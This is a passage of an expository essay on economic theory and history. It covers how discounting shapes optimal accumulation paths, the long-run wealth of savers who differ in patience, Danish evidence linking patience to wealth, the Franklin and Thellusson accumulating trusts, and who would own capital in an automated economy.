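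With many goods, the result is harder to prove and less neutral between goals. A planner that likes bread and one that likes music need different equipment for as long as they keep consuming, so each has its own long-run path. The theorems concern one planner starting from different stocks. In 1976 José Scheinkman, and separately David Cass and Karl Shell, proved the first versions with discounting. Lionel McKenzie extended them in 1983, showing that for discount factors above some bound, the optimal path eventually enters a neighbourhood of a stationary path, on which the stocks never change, and stays there.

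The bound exists because discounting weakens the value-loss method. Without discounting, a planner that stays away from the best stationary path loses value every period, and the total grows without limit until it exceeds any one-time loss from moving there. With discounting, the total is finite. If moving loses 20 units now and staying away loses 1 unit in every later period, moving is worthwhile only if γ/(1−γ) exceeds 20, which requires γ above about 0.952. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 21 steps, roughly the number of periods it takes for the undiscounted losses to add up to the loss from moving.

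McKenzie's bound therefore differs between economies. It also depends on how close the optimal path must stay to the stationary path, since a looser standard allows a lower discount factor. Within that distance, the stocks may keep cycling, or even move chaotically, unless the economy meets further conditions.

### What a very impatient planner may do

Below the bound, optimal paths may not approach the long-run path at all. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that almost any pattern of accumulation can be optimal if the discount factor is small enough. For any sufficiently smooth rule that sets next period's stock based on the current stock, they show how to construct a growth problem in which that rule is optimal.

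A simple construction works backwards from the rule. Let x be the stock now, y the stock next period, and θ(x) the rule to justify. Choose some function C(x) and define

W(x, y) = yθ(x) − y²/2 + C(x)

For any x, W is highest at y = θ(x), where it equals V(x) = θ(x)²/2 + C(x). Now give the planner the one-period utility

u(x, y) = W(x, y) − γV(y)

The planner maximizes this period's utility plus the discounted value of the stock it carries forward, u(x, y) + γV(y). This sum equals W(x, y), so the planner always picks θ(x).

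The hard part is making u an ordinary utility function, one that rises with current stock, falls with saving and has diminishing returns throughout. V also has diminishing returns, so subtracting γV(y) weakens those of u, and γ must be small for u to keep them. All the requirements hold when the stock is measured as a fraction of its maximum, θ(x) = 4x(1−x), which is a standard example of a chaotic rule, C(x) = 200x − 14.5x², and γ = 0.01. A planner that starts with 30 percent of the maximum stock then holds 84, 54, 99, 2 and 9 percent in the next five periods. It builds its stock almost to the maximum and then lets nearly all of it go, without any mistake or outside shock.

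Boldrin and Montrucchio choose the economy to fit the pattern, so an impatient planner in a given economy may still have a steady plan. But below the bound, the path depends on the details of tastes and technology, so an argument can't rely on planners accumulating "in general."

Economists later worked out how impatient a planner must be for the optimal path to repeat every three periods. They concentrated on three-period cycles because, in a model with one stock, a continuous rule that allows one also allows cycles of every other length and paths that never settle down. By the mid-1990s they had examples with discount factors around 0.36 and a proof that none existed above 0.5478. In 1996 Tapan Mitra, and separately Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, found that the exact limit for a general class of growth models is (3−√5)/2, or about 0.382. For any discount factor below this limit, some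 economy in the class has an optimal three-period cycle, and at or above it none does.

If a period is a year, a planner at this limit values next year's utility at 38 percent of this year's, which few economists would assume. If a period is 25 years, about the life of a power station, the limit means discounting at about 4 percent a year. A low discount factor also isn't enough on its own to produce cycles in a given economy. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, found the exact conditions for three-period cycles in one two-sector model, which depend on labour productivity and the rate at which capital wears out as well as the discount factor.

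A planner may also let the stock run down for good. In one-good models where returns increase while the stock is small and diminish later, a planner with a discount factor near 1 builds up to a high long-run stock, and one with a low discount factor runs its stock down to zero. For discount factors in between, the planner accumulates if its starting stock is above a critical level and runs the stock down if it is below, so a slightly larger starting stock can lead to accumulation instead of depletion even when the goal and discount factor are the same.

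### One planner, known technology and no rivals

The classical theorem assumes a single planner with one objective. An economy of many households has no such planner, but a competitive market leads to the same kind of convergence if all households have the same discount factor and it is close enough to 1. This is because the market outcome is the one a planner would choose to maximize a weighted sum of the households' utilities, with weights that depend on each household's wealth. If households differ in patience, wealth moves between them over time, and the long-run path of the economy may depend on who ends up with the wealth.

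The turnpike result can still hold when technology changes over time, provided the planner knows the changes in advance. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved turnpike theorems for an economy that varies over time but has no uncertainty, and his proofs do not require a balanced growth path. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, found that when production possibilities vary, the prices that support efficient paths converge under certain conditions. In such economies, optimal paths converge on one another, and the turnpike changes over time.

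Uncertainty about the technology is a bigger problem. Suppose the ships planner thinks there is an even chance that the supposedly fastest mix will grow at only 5 percent instead of 10, and it can find out only by converting. Converting then maximizes its expected number of ships only if the end date is at least about 16 years away, up from 9.6. With 12 years to go, it builds ships from the first day, while the cathedrals planner, if it is sure of the 10 percent, converts first. Their paths differ from the start only because their beliefs differ.

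A planner may also face more than one turnpike. Trélat and Zuazua give an example in which two steady states are equally good, and a small change in the starting point, somewhere between 1.16 and 1.17 on their scale, switches the optimal path from one to the other. In another run of the same system, with the final state free, paths with horizons shorter than about 2.3 time units stay near a steady state that is only locally optimal, while those with longer horizons go to one that is globally optimal. A longer horizon makes the more distant steady state worth reaching, as in the delayed-options examples for POWER.

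Rivals weaken the case for the detour most directly. If we read the table above as the number of ships each planner could have at a given date, a planner that takes the detour is behind for almost ten years. It could field 64 ships against a rival's 100 on the first day, and 103 against 128 after five years. If the rival can attack, the planner may not survive until the detour would have put it ahead. It then has reason to build ships early, even if it would have taken the detour without a rival.

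Trélat and Zuazua describe turnpike results for games with a very large number of small players. Under certain conditions on the players' cost functions, the whole population stays near a steady state for most of a long game. In that steady state, no player gains by changing its own plan, but the mix need not be the one that would grow fastest if everyone cooperated.

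## Two savers of unequal patience in one economy

The classical turnpike theorems don't determine who ends up owning the capital when households discount at different rates. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey mainly asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed for most of the paper that the nation gives later enjoyments full weight, and wrote that discounting them "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". In the last two pages, he considered families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate.

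By the break-even condition, a family whose discount rate ρ is below the interest rate r saves and raises its consumption each year until it reaches what Ramsey calls bliss, an income beyond which more money brings no more enjoyment. A family with ρ above r consumes less each year. It uses up its capital, then borrows until it has barely enough to live on after paying the interest. In equilibrium, society therefore splits into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Economists call this the Ramsey conjecture.

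### Why the interest rate falls to the lowest discount rate

In Ramsey's version, families with different discount rates can all stay at bliss, because none of them wants more. Later models usually assume that extra consumption is always worth something, so a family with ρ below r keeps saving. Its saving adds to the economy's capital. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last, so the interest rate falls.

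When the interest rate r falls below a household's discount rate, that household starts to consume its capital. The rate stops falling when it reaches the discount rate of the most patient household, which then has no reason to add to its wealth or run it down. Every other household has a higher discount rate and keeps consuming its capital until none is left. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that when households cannot borrow against future wages, an economy has a steady state in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages. Without the borrowing limit, impatient households would also spend their future wages in advance, as in Ramsey's version.

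A household can lose all its capital without becoming poor. In the economy from the example of Koopmans's planner, output is proportional to the cube root of capital. If half the households discount at 1 percent a year and half at 3 percent, the interest rate settles at 1 percent. The economy then has about 5.2 times as much capital as it would if everyone discounted at 3 percent, and wages are 73 percent higher. The impatient households own no capital, but they consume about 15 percent more than they would if everyone discounted at 3 percent and owned an equal share of the capital.

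The patient households consume twice as much as the impatient ones. If only one household in a hundred were patient, the capital stock would eventually be just as large, and each patient household would consume about 51 times as much as an impatient one. The higher wages depend on capital making workers more productive, so workers would not receive them in an economy where machines replaced labor.

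### How fast the patient saver catches up

Ramsey noted that an economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium, because a nation can't save a great deal in a short time. The speed is easiest to calculate when returns are constant, so that the interest rate r does not fall as capital grows. Takashi Hayashi points out that households then divide into two classes, one whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence and one whose wealth grows without limit.

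A saver has wealth W, no wages, and a constant return r. Its utility from consuming C in a year is C^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or log C when θ = 1. The number θ measures the saver's dislike of uneven consumption. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more unit falls by θ percent, so a saver with a high θ gains little from being richer later.

A unit that the saver sets aside grows at rate r, while the weight on the future shrinks at rate ρ. If the value of an extra unit of consumption falls over time at the rate r−ρ, these effects cancel, and the saver can't do better by moving consumption earlier or later. Since that value falls θ percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, consumption must grow at

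g = (r−ρ)/θ

If r exceeds g, the best plan is to consume a constant fraction r−g of wealth W each year, so wealth also grows at rate g. The saver earns rW and reinvests gW, so it saves a share (r−ρ)/(θr) of its income, or (r−ρ)/r when θ = 1. Ramsey also found that this kind of utility leads to a constant saving share, which is 1/θ at any interest rate for a saver that does not discount.

Now suppose there are two savers with the same θ and the same return. The ratio of their wealth grows at the difference between their growth rates, (ρ₂−ρ₁)/θ, and r cancels out. If θ = 1, the savers discount at 1 and 3 percent, and the patient saver starts with 1 percent of all wealth, the time it takes to match the other is

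ln(99)/0.02 ≈ 230 years

| Return r | Wealth growth, patient | Wealth growth, impatient | Income saved, patient | Income saved, impatient | Years until wealth is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | −1% | 50% | −50% | 230 |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 80% | 40% | 230 |
| 30% | 29% | 27% | 97% | 90% | 230 |

When θ = 1, each saver consumes a fraction ρ of its wealth every year, whatever the return, so the impatient saver's wealth always grows two percentage points more slowly than the patient saver's. At a return of 30 percent, these two points are a small part of income, and even the impatient saver reinvests 90 percent. If each saver's saving rate instead stayed fixed as the return changed, a higher return would widen the gap between their growth rates.

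The two savers have equal wealth after 230 years in every row, but the amount depends on the return. If they start with 100 units between them, each has about 10 units by then at a 2 percent return, 9,800 at 5 percent and 10^29 at 30 percent. No economy could grow enough to reach 10^29 units, so a 30 percent return would have to fall long before the patient saver caught up. Thirty years at 30 percent would raise the patient saver's share of wealth from 1 percent to only 1.8 percent.

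At any constant return, the patient saver has about 7 percent of the wealth after a century and 90 percent after 340 years. Its consumption takes longer than its wealth to match the other saver's, about 285 years, because it spends a smaller fraction of its wealth. If θ is 2 for both savers, the patient one takes about 460 years to match the other's wealth.

The calculation depends on both savers earning the same return. If the impatient saver's discount rate is two points higher, a skill or privilege that raises their return from 5 to 7 percent a year lets them keep pace with the patient saver, who still earns 5 percent.

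### Patience and accurate beliefs

Returns are uncertain in real markets, and savers who disagree about the odds can bet against each other. Lawrence Blume and David Easley coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that such bets move wealth towards rational decision-makers. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) summarizes their 2006 results on which savers keep their wealth in the long run. In their simplest case, savers have logarithmic utility (θ = 1) and the market is complete, so for every possible event they can buy a claim that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

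A saver with logarithmic utility divides its investment among the claims in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the events. After each period its wealth is

W_new = γ × (q/price) × W

where γ is its discount factor, q is the probability it had assigned to the event that happened, and the price is that of the corresponding claim. Both savers face the same price, so the ratio of their wealth changes only through γ and q. Over many periods, the saver with the higher survival index gains:

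survival index = log γ − I

Here I is the relative entropy of the true probabilities p with respect to the saver's beliefs q, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all events. It is zero if the saver's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Since log γ = −ρ when a period is a year, a belief error has the same effect on survival as a higher discount rate.

Suppose savers bet each year on a fair coin. A saver who discounts at 1 percent but thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time has I ≈ 0.020, which almost exactly cancels their advantage over a saver who discounts at 3 percent and knows the odds. If the first saver instead believes 65 percent, I ≈ 0.047 and they eventually have less wealth than the second. If the second saver starts with 1 percent of the wealth, they catch up after about 170 years on average, though luck could easily shift the date by a century.

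Blume and Easley prove that if markets are complete and total income stays within fixed bounds, the consumption of every saver whose index is below the highest in the market falls to zero. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, and prices end up reflecting the survivor's beliefs, which can be wrong if the saver survived through patience.

Among equally patient savers who learn the odds, small differences in how they learn can affect who survives. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies investors who all try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible. An investor's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls below the logarithm of the wealth it would have had under the best fixed investment rule, chosen in hindsight. An investor survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

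A Bayesian learner updates probabilities over a finite list of models. If the true model is on the list, even an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with time loses almost all its share of wealth to the Bayesian. If every model on the list is slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses to any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. Slow learning matters less against a less patient saver, because the effect of a constant advantage in patience grows in proportion to time and eventually outweighs regret that grows only logarithmically.

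### Conditions under which patience loses

The survival index changes if the economy keeps growing and savers differ in θ. When total consumption grows at rate x, a saver needs an interest rate of ρ + θx to keep its own consumption growing at the same pace. If beliefs are accurate, the saver who needs the lowest rate survives. Suppose one saver has ρ = 1 percent and θ = 3, and another has ρ = 3 percent and θ = 1. If the economy does not grow, the first saver survives. At 2 percent growth, the first needs an interest rate of 7 percent and the second needs only 5 percent, so the less patient saver ends up with the wealth. At 1 percent growth, both need 4 percent.

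In standard models θ also measures dislike of risk, so economists often describe this as an effect of different risk attitudes. Blume and Easley consider that description misleading, since the effect also occurs in an economy without risk. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently wrong beliefs to dominate the market. If investors differ only in their beliefs, those with wrong beliefs lose out in the limit, but extremely slowly in Yan's calibrations.

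Incomplete markets can reverse the outcome even when savers are equally patient. In an example by Blume and Easley, two savers can buy only one asset. One knows that the asset doubles an investment each period, and the other wrongly thinks it triples it. Both have θ = 1/2, a value at which a higher expected return makes a person save more. The informed saver invests a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist invests three-eighths, so the optimist's relative wealth grows by half every period. After ten periods, the informed saver has less than 3 percent of their combined wealth.

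The informed saver loses because it has no way to bet against the optimist's mistake. Adding the missing claims to the example makes the optimist's wealth vanish instead. Blume and Easley report another such case from Beker and Chattopadhyay, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs can lose everything in a market with only money and one risky asset.

Wages and the arrival of new people also limit concentration. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, models population growth as the entry of new agents who own nothing at first and whom existing agents do not take into account. Depending on the conditions, the most patient agents either own all the capital or share it with less patient ones. Ramsey had already considered people who do not care about their heirs. Each generation starts work without capital, saves for old age, and spends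 everything before it dies, though its more patient members hold more on average.

A tax on capital income at the same rate for both savers doesn't change the 230 years if the government spends the revenue elsewhere, because it lowers both growth rates equally. To keep the patient saver's wealth from growing faster than the other's, a tax on its capital income alone would have to be 40 percent at a 5 percent return but about 7 percent at a 30 percent return. An annual tax of 2 percent of the patient saver's wealth would do this at any return. Carroll and Young (2018) consider a capital income tax that pays for transfers either to all households or only to those that live on wages. The tax reduces inequality because wage earners' income shrinks by less than capital owners' does.

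Patience may also change with wealth. If people become more impatient as they get richer, a patient saver eventually stops pulling ahead. Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, note that Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey used this assumption to ensure a stable distribution of capital in a growth model. Irving Fisher made the opposite assumption, that poverty makes present needs more pressing. In that case, a saver who gains early becomes more patient, and the gap widens further.

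### Trade between patient and impatient savers

An impatient saver may be getting what it wants when it borrows from a patient one to consume early, and both prefer the deal to no trade. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) examines such trades in an economy where people divide a given amount of income at each date. It shows that a person's consumption rises over time if their discount rate is below the group's average, which gives more weight to people who are more tolerant of changes in consumption.

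Suppose that two people each receive one unit of income every year, forever, and have logarithmic utility. One discounts at 1 percent a year and the other at 3 percent. If they can trade at market prices, they consume:

| Year | Patient person | Impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

Each saver judges the plan by their own discount rate. The plan is as good as a permanent 15 percent rise in income for the impatient saver and a 10 percent rise for the patient one. The interest rate starts at 2.5 percent and falls towards 1 percent as the patient saver's share of consumption grows. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that a group's discount rate generally falls over time if people tolerate larger changes in consumption as they consume more.

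The deal depends on enforcement because only the patient person continues to prefer it. After about 16 years, the impatient person would rather leave the deal and consume its own unit each year, even though it is still consuming about 1.37 units. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that people can commit to their plans at the start. Kochov and Song report that full trade may be impossible without commitment. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner found that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an efficient plan eventually gives the impatient player less than it could secure on its own, so no equilibrium sustains the plan, however patient both players are.

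The claim that both sides gain also assumes that a discount rate describes everything a saver cares about. A family that consumes its capital today leaves less to its descendants, who had no part in the decision. If someone wants quick results but also cares who controls resources in three centuries, a 3 percent discount rate would understate their loss from falling behind.

When two savers bet because they assign different probabilities to an event, both expect to gain, but at least one has the odds wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank financial markets when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restricting trade is desirable. Its reasoning covers such bets, but patient and impatient savers can gain from trade even if they agree on all the facts.

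The two savers may also want to fund the same thing, such as a vaccine programme, instead of their own consumption. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that, in the simplest settings, the more patient funder spends nothing at first and the less patient one spends nothing later. The less patient funder has a first-mover advantage because it can spend its money early and leave the patient funder to pay for later years.

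## Patient saving in practice: Danish households and two accumulating trusts

If the theory that patient savers end up richest holds outside models, patient people should be wealthier than others of the same age, and money that nobody spends should keep compounding. Danish records allow a test of the first claim within a lifetime. Two eighteenth-century wills, left by people who wanted their money to earn interest long after they died, provide evidence on the second.

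### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured the patience of 3,620 Danes in an online experiment and linked their choices to official records of their wealth. The participants were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven. In each task they had ten blocks of money, each worth DKK 25 (about $4), due in eight weeks. They could delay any number of blocks by another eight weeks, and each delayed block grew by 5 to 25 percent, depending on the task. Each person's patience score was the average share of blocks they delayed across five such tasks. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision for each participant.

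The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution of their age group than the least patient third, and the gap was stable from 2001 to 2015. People with the highest patience score had on average DKK 215,000 (about $33,000) more than people with the lowest, a difference of nearly half the median wealth in the sample. Education made about as much difference as patience, and parents' wealth about twice as much. Patience alone accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in wealth rank, so it was a weak predictor of any one person's wealth.

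Among people with less than a month's income in liquid assets, patience made no measurable difference to wealth. Theory predicts this, because people who have spent their savings and cannot borrow more end up with the same low wealth whether they are slightly or extremely impatient. Near the top of the wealth distribution, the wealth gap between people with the highest and lowest patience scores was about DKK 615,000.

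Patient people might be wealthier for reasons other than saving. Epper and colleagues therefore added 70 control variables, including education, income and its growth, school grades, wealth at age 18, parents' wealth and attitude to risk. The wealth gap between people with the highest and lowest patience scores shrank from 11.4 to 8.5 percentiles. The researchers regard the remaining three-quarters of the gap as suggestive evidence that patient people save more. They also found that the gap widened gradually between the ages of 18 and 40. In a 2019 summary, the University of Copenhagen went further, saying the results suggested a causal mechanism.

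Nobody can assign patience to people at random, so some unmeasured trait could still explain the link. Wealth might also make people patient, since someone with savings can more easily wait eight weeks for more money. To address this, the researchers used a 1973 survey of 2,548 people aged 18 to 21, who had chosen between a job with an average salary from the start and jobs that paid less at first and more later. Those who chose the steepest path ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth about three decades later than those who chose the flat one. Their wealth in middle age can't have affected their answers in 1973, though a comfortable childhood might have. The records don't identify most of the respondents' parents, so the researchers could not control for parental wealth. With the available controls, the gap in 2001 fell from 7.7 to 3.2 percentiles.

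The experiment ranks people by patience but probably does not measure how they discount their savings. The answers imply average discount rates of 39 to 51 percent a year. In the two-saver model with logarithmic utility, one extra percentage point of discounting leaves a saver with 18 percent less wealth after twenty years. In the Danish data, an extra point is associated with a wealth difference of at most DKK 918, or about 0.2 percent of median wealth. The model ignores wages, and including them would weaken the modeled effect, but the size of the gap between the model and the data suggests that people treat small payments a few weeks apart differently from their life savings.

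Horn and Kiss (2019), in *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates*, found a similar pattern in a representative Hungarian survey that used hypothetical choices. More patient people tended to do better in education, income and wealth, financial decisions and health, but they were no less likely to be unemployed.

A newer Danish study, *Economic preferences predict higher-education choices* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2026), measured patience in 3,132 people aged 18 and 19 before they made an important investment decision, their choice of higher education. More patient people applied to longer programmes and to ones whose graduates' earnings rose faster, after controls for grades and family background. Patience predicted the length of a programme about a quarter as well as school grades did. Tuition in Denmark is free and students receive stipends, so lack of money is a less likely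 explanation than it would be elsewhere.

This study provides no direct evidence about wealth, and one of its researchers, Søren Leth-Petersen, cautions in Aarhus University's *It Pays to Wait* that it cannot show that preferences cause inequality. But if patience leads people to study for longer, controlling for education removes part of patience's effect on wealth, so the 2020 result of 8.5 percentiles may be too low.

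### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 to the people of Boston and the same amount to the people of Philadelphia, and he wanted the funds to last for two centuries after his death. He set the terms in an addition to his will, reprinted in *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923). The managers would lend the money at 5 percent interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Each borrower needed two guarantors and had to repay a tenth of the loan every year, and the managers would lend out the repayments and interest again.

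Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each town would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, growing it to £4,061,000. About a quarter of that would go to the town and the rest to the state. Franklin left its use to them, "not presuming to carry my views farther", so the second century of the plan was goal-neutral accumulation.

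*Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reported that Boston's fund was worth $4.5 million and Philadelphia's $2 million by April 1990. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts Franklin's combined forecast for the two funds at $36 million. That is $18 million each, so Boston reached about a quarter of its forecast and Philadelphia about a ninth.

| Fund | Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
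|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1791–1891 | $4,867 | $391,000 | 4.5% |
| Philadelphia | 1791–1891 | $4,867 | about $130,000 | 3.3% |
| Boston, after first payout | 1894–1990 | $102,000 | $4.5 million | 4.0% |
| Philadelphia, after first payout | 1907–1990 | $39,000 | $2 million | 4.8% |

In its first century, Boston's fund grew only half a percentage point a year more slowly than Franklin had assumed, but this left it 40 percent below his forecast.

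Much of the difference between the cities dates from that century. Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reproduces an 1836 letter in which Boston's treasurer reported that guarantors had repaid all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. Only four loans had balances that nobody could collect. As factories replaced workshops, demand for loans dried up, and the managers moved the money into savings accounts and a life insurance company. The fund grew by about 4.3 percent a year up to 1866 and about 5.1 percent over the next 25 years, when it made few loans.

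In 1838, the treasurer of Philadelphia's fund used it to buy shares in the city's gas works. According to PineStraw's *Follow the Money*, a review of a history of the bequests, this slowed the fund's growth and made it a tool of corruption and patronage. Schwartz (2010) adds in *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving* that Philadelphia officials diverted large sums to cover the city's public debt, and that Boston officials spent some of their city's fund on construction projects. BenefitsPRO (2017) reports that a Boston banker credited his city's better result to "keeping the politicians out".

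According to BenefitsPRO, Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's in 1890 and five times as large half a century later. By 1990 it was only a little over twice as large, so Philadelphia's fund must have grown about 1.6 percentage points a year faster over those last fifty years. Better management in Boston therefore doesn't explain that period. Boston's caution may have protected its fund from politicians and later reduced its return somewhat.

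Franklin also made no allowance for rising prices in his forecast. The historian Whitfield Bell told Butterfield that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought what $1 million bought in 1990, though an exact comparison is difficult. If the cities had left all the money invested at the same growth rates, they would have had about $27 million, for a real return of roughly 1.7 percent a year. If Bell's figure is double the true value, the return was about 2 percent. By the break-even condition r > ρ, waiting was worthwhile only for someone whose discount rate was below the real return.

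The managers also had to fight for control of the money. Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia During the First Hundred Years* describes how a lawsuit by Franklin's heirs held up Boston's first payout until their final appeal failed in 1893. The managers chose to build a trade school, but the city treasurer challenged their right to spend the money, and a new mayor later challenged their right to manage the fund. In 1904 the state's highest court removed the aldermen from the board and gave itself the power to appoint managers. The school opened in 1908, 17 years after the date Franklin had set, with an endowment from Andrew Carnegie that matched the fund.

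The uses of the remaining money drifted too. Mental Floss reports that Boston's fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990. A 1958 state law would have ended part of the trust early and paid the money to the foundation that ran the school, if the court agreed, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) records. The trust nevertheless ran to 1991. Nealon (1993) reported the court's ruling that the city and state, not the school, should receive the nearly $5 million that remained. The legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school, according to Appalachian State University's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*

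Philadelphia first planned to spend its $520,000 on a concert featuring Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a panel recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade.

### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker who had settled in England, died in 1797 and left his wife and children annuities and legacies. He put the rest of his fortune, about £600,000, into a trust. The trustees had to use all its income to buy more land until the death of the last son, grandson or great-grandson who was alive or conceived when he died. They would then divide the property among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive in 1797 could inherit it. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) traces the case and its consequences.

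According to an early court report, the trust would hold more than £19 million if it lasted seventy years and earned 5 percent. The family sued within nine months to overturn the will. At the time, English law let people direct that income accumulate for as long as they could postpone ownership of the property, which was up to 21 years after the death of someone already alive. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords confirmed this in 1805.

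Loughborough had meanwhile asked Parliament to change the law. The Accumulations Act 1800 allowed income to accumulate only for the giver's lifetime, for 21 years after the giver's death, or while certain beneficiaries were children. It did not apply to Thellusson's will.

The last of nine qualifying descendants died in 1856. In 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, less than Thellusson had put in. The £19 million forecast is a poor basis for comparison, because the trust lasted less than sixty years and never earned 5 percent. According to a later Lord Chancellor, Henry Brougham, the property brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, about 3.3 percent of its value. Compounded at that rate, it would have reached about £4.2 million by 1856.

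Legal costs explain some of the shortfall. The litigation lasted about sixty years, generated more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000, by the historian Peter Polden's estimate. Invested at 3.3 percent as the bills arrived, that money would have grown to about £450,000, only an eighth of the shortfall. Low returns on land and slow administration by the Court of Chancery, which had taken control of the property, may account for much of the rest.

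The 1800 Act outlasted the trust. Parliament extended it to Scottish land in 1848, and replaced it with similar rules for England in 1925 and for Scotland in 1961. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 removed the restriction for most English trusts, but still generally limits charities to 21 years of accumulation. By 2010 the Scottish Law Commission thought fear of vast landed estates no longer justified the restriction, which had also proved complex and easy to break by accident. Scotland legislated for repeal in 2024, according to *Thellusson v Woodford* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

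### Costs and control

A trust that spends nothing saves like someone with a discount rate of zero. If it earns a return r and loses a fraction f of its value each year to costs and mismanagement, it grows at r − f. In the two-saver model with logarithmic utility, the wealth of an owner with discount rate ρ grows at r − ρ, so the trust grows faster only if f is less than ρ.

Thellusson's trust did not meet this condition for any ordinary level of impatience. If the family had owned the property outright, earned the same 3.3 percent and discounted at 3 percent, they could have consumed about £18,000 in the first year and slightly more each year over the next six decades, and still owned about £730,000 in 1856, which is more than the trust had.

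The founder of a trust also risks having the money put to a different use. If the founder cares only about the original purpose, this risk works like the risk of shutdown. With a 1 percent chance each year that a court, a legislature or the managers redirect the money, the chance that the purpose lasts 200 years is about 13 percent. Even a founder with no impatience should then discount the plan by about 1 percent a year. Franklin's case was less stark, since a technical school still helps young tradesmen.

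Some founders try to reduce the risk. Thellusson's will asked the legislature not to alter it, and if his sons left no male descendants, the money was to go to the Crown to help pay off the national debt. The Scottish Law Commission speculates that this may have been meant to win the favour of the authorities. A plan may still fail if it takes too much from the living. John M'Culloch tied up the rents of his estates for sixty years after he and his wife had both died. In 1752 a Scottish court struck down the settlement because his heirs would "starve" while the fortune grew.

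The risk may also rise with the size of the fund. Appalachian State's history attributes the Boston lawsuits to the growth of Franklin's fund into a sizable pool of capital. During the debate on the 1800 Act, Lord Hawkesbury warned of the danger to the state if one person came to possess "too great a mass of property". Parliament acted on a forecast of how Thellusson's trust would grow, more than half a century before anyone could know that it would not.

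## Who would own an automated economy

Thellusson's trust never became the vast estate that Parliament feared, and the most patient Danes are only moderately richer than their peers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect patience to matter much more once machines can do all the work. They argue that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are wealthiest when automation arrives, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the longest term.

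### Why accumulation used to limit itself

The essay revisits Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and each hour of work earns more, because extra tools add little without more workers to use them.

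The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of national income and capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the share rises to 49 percent, and it would reach 87 percent if capital per worker rose a hundredfold. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States.

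If robots can build and run more robots, returns on capital need not fall as capital grows, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. Income inequality then depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. They put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in houses, which they expect to gain little from automation.

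Even if everyone in an automated economy saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Automation would also remove the usual way for people without wealth to build it. Today someone whose parents spent the family fortune can still save from wages, but wages would be a negligible share of income in an automated economy.

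### The four advantages

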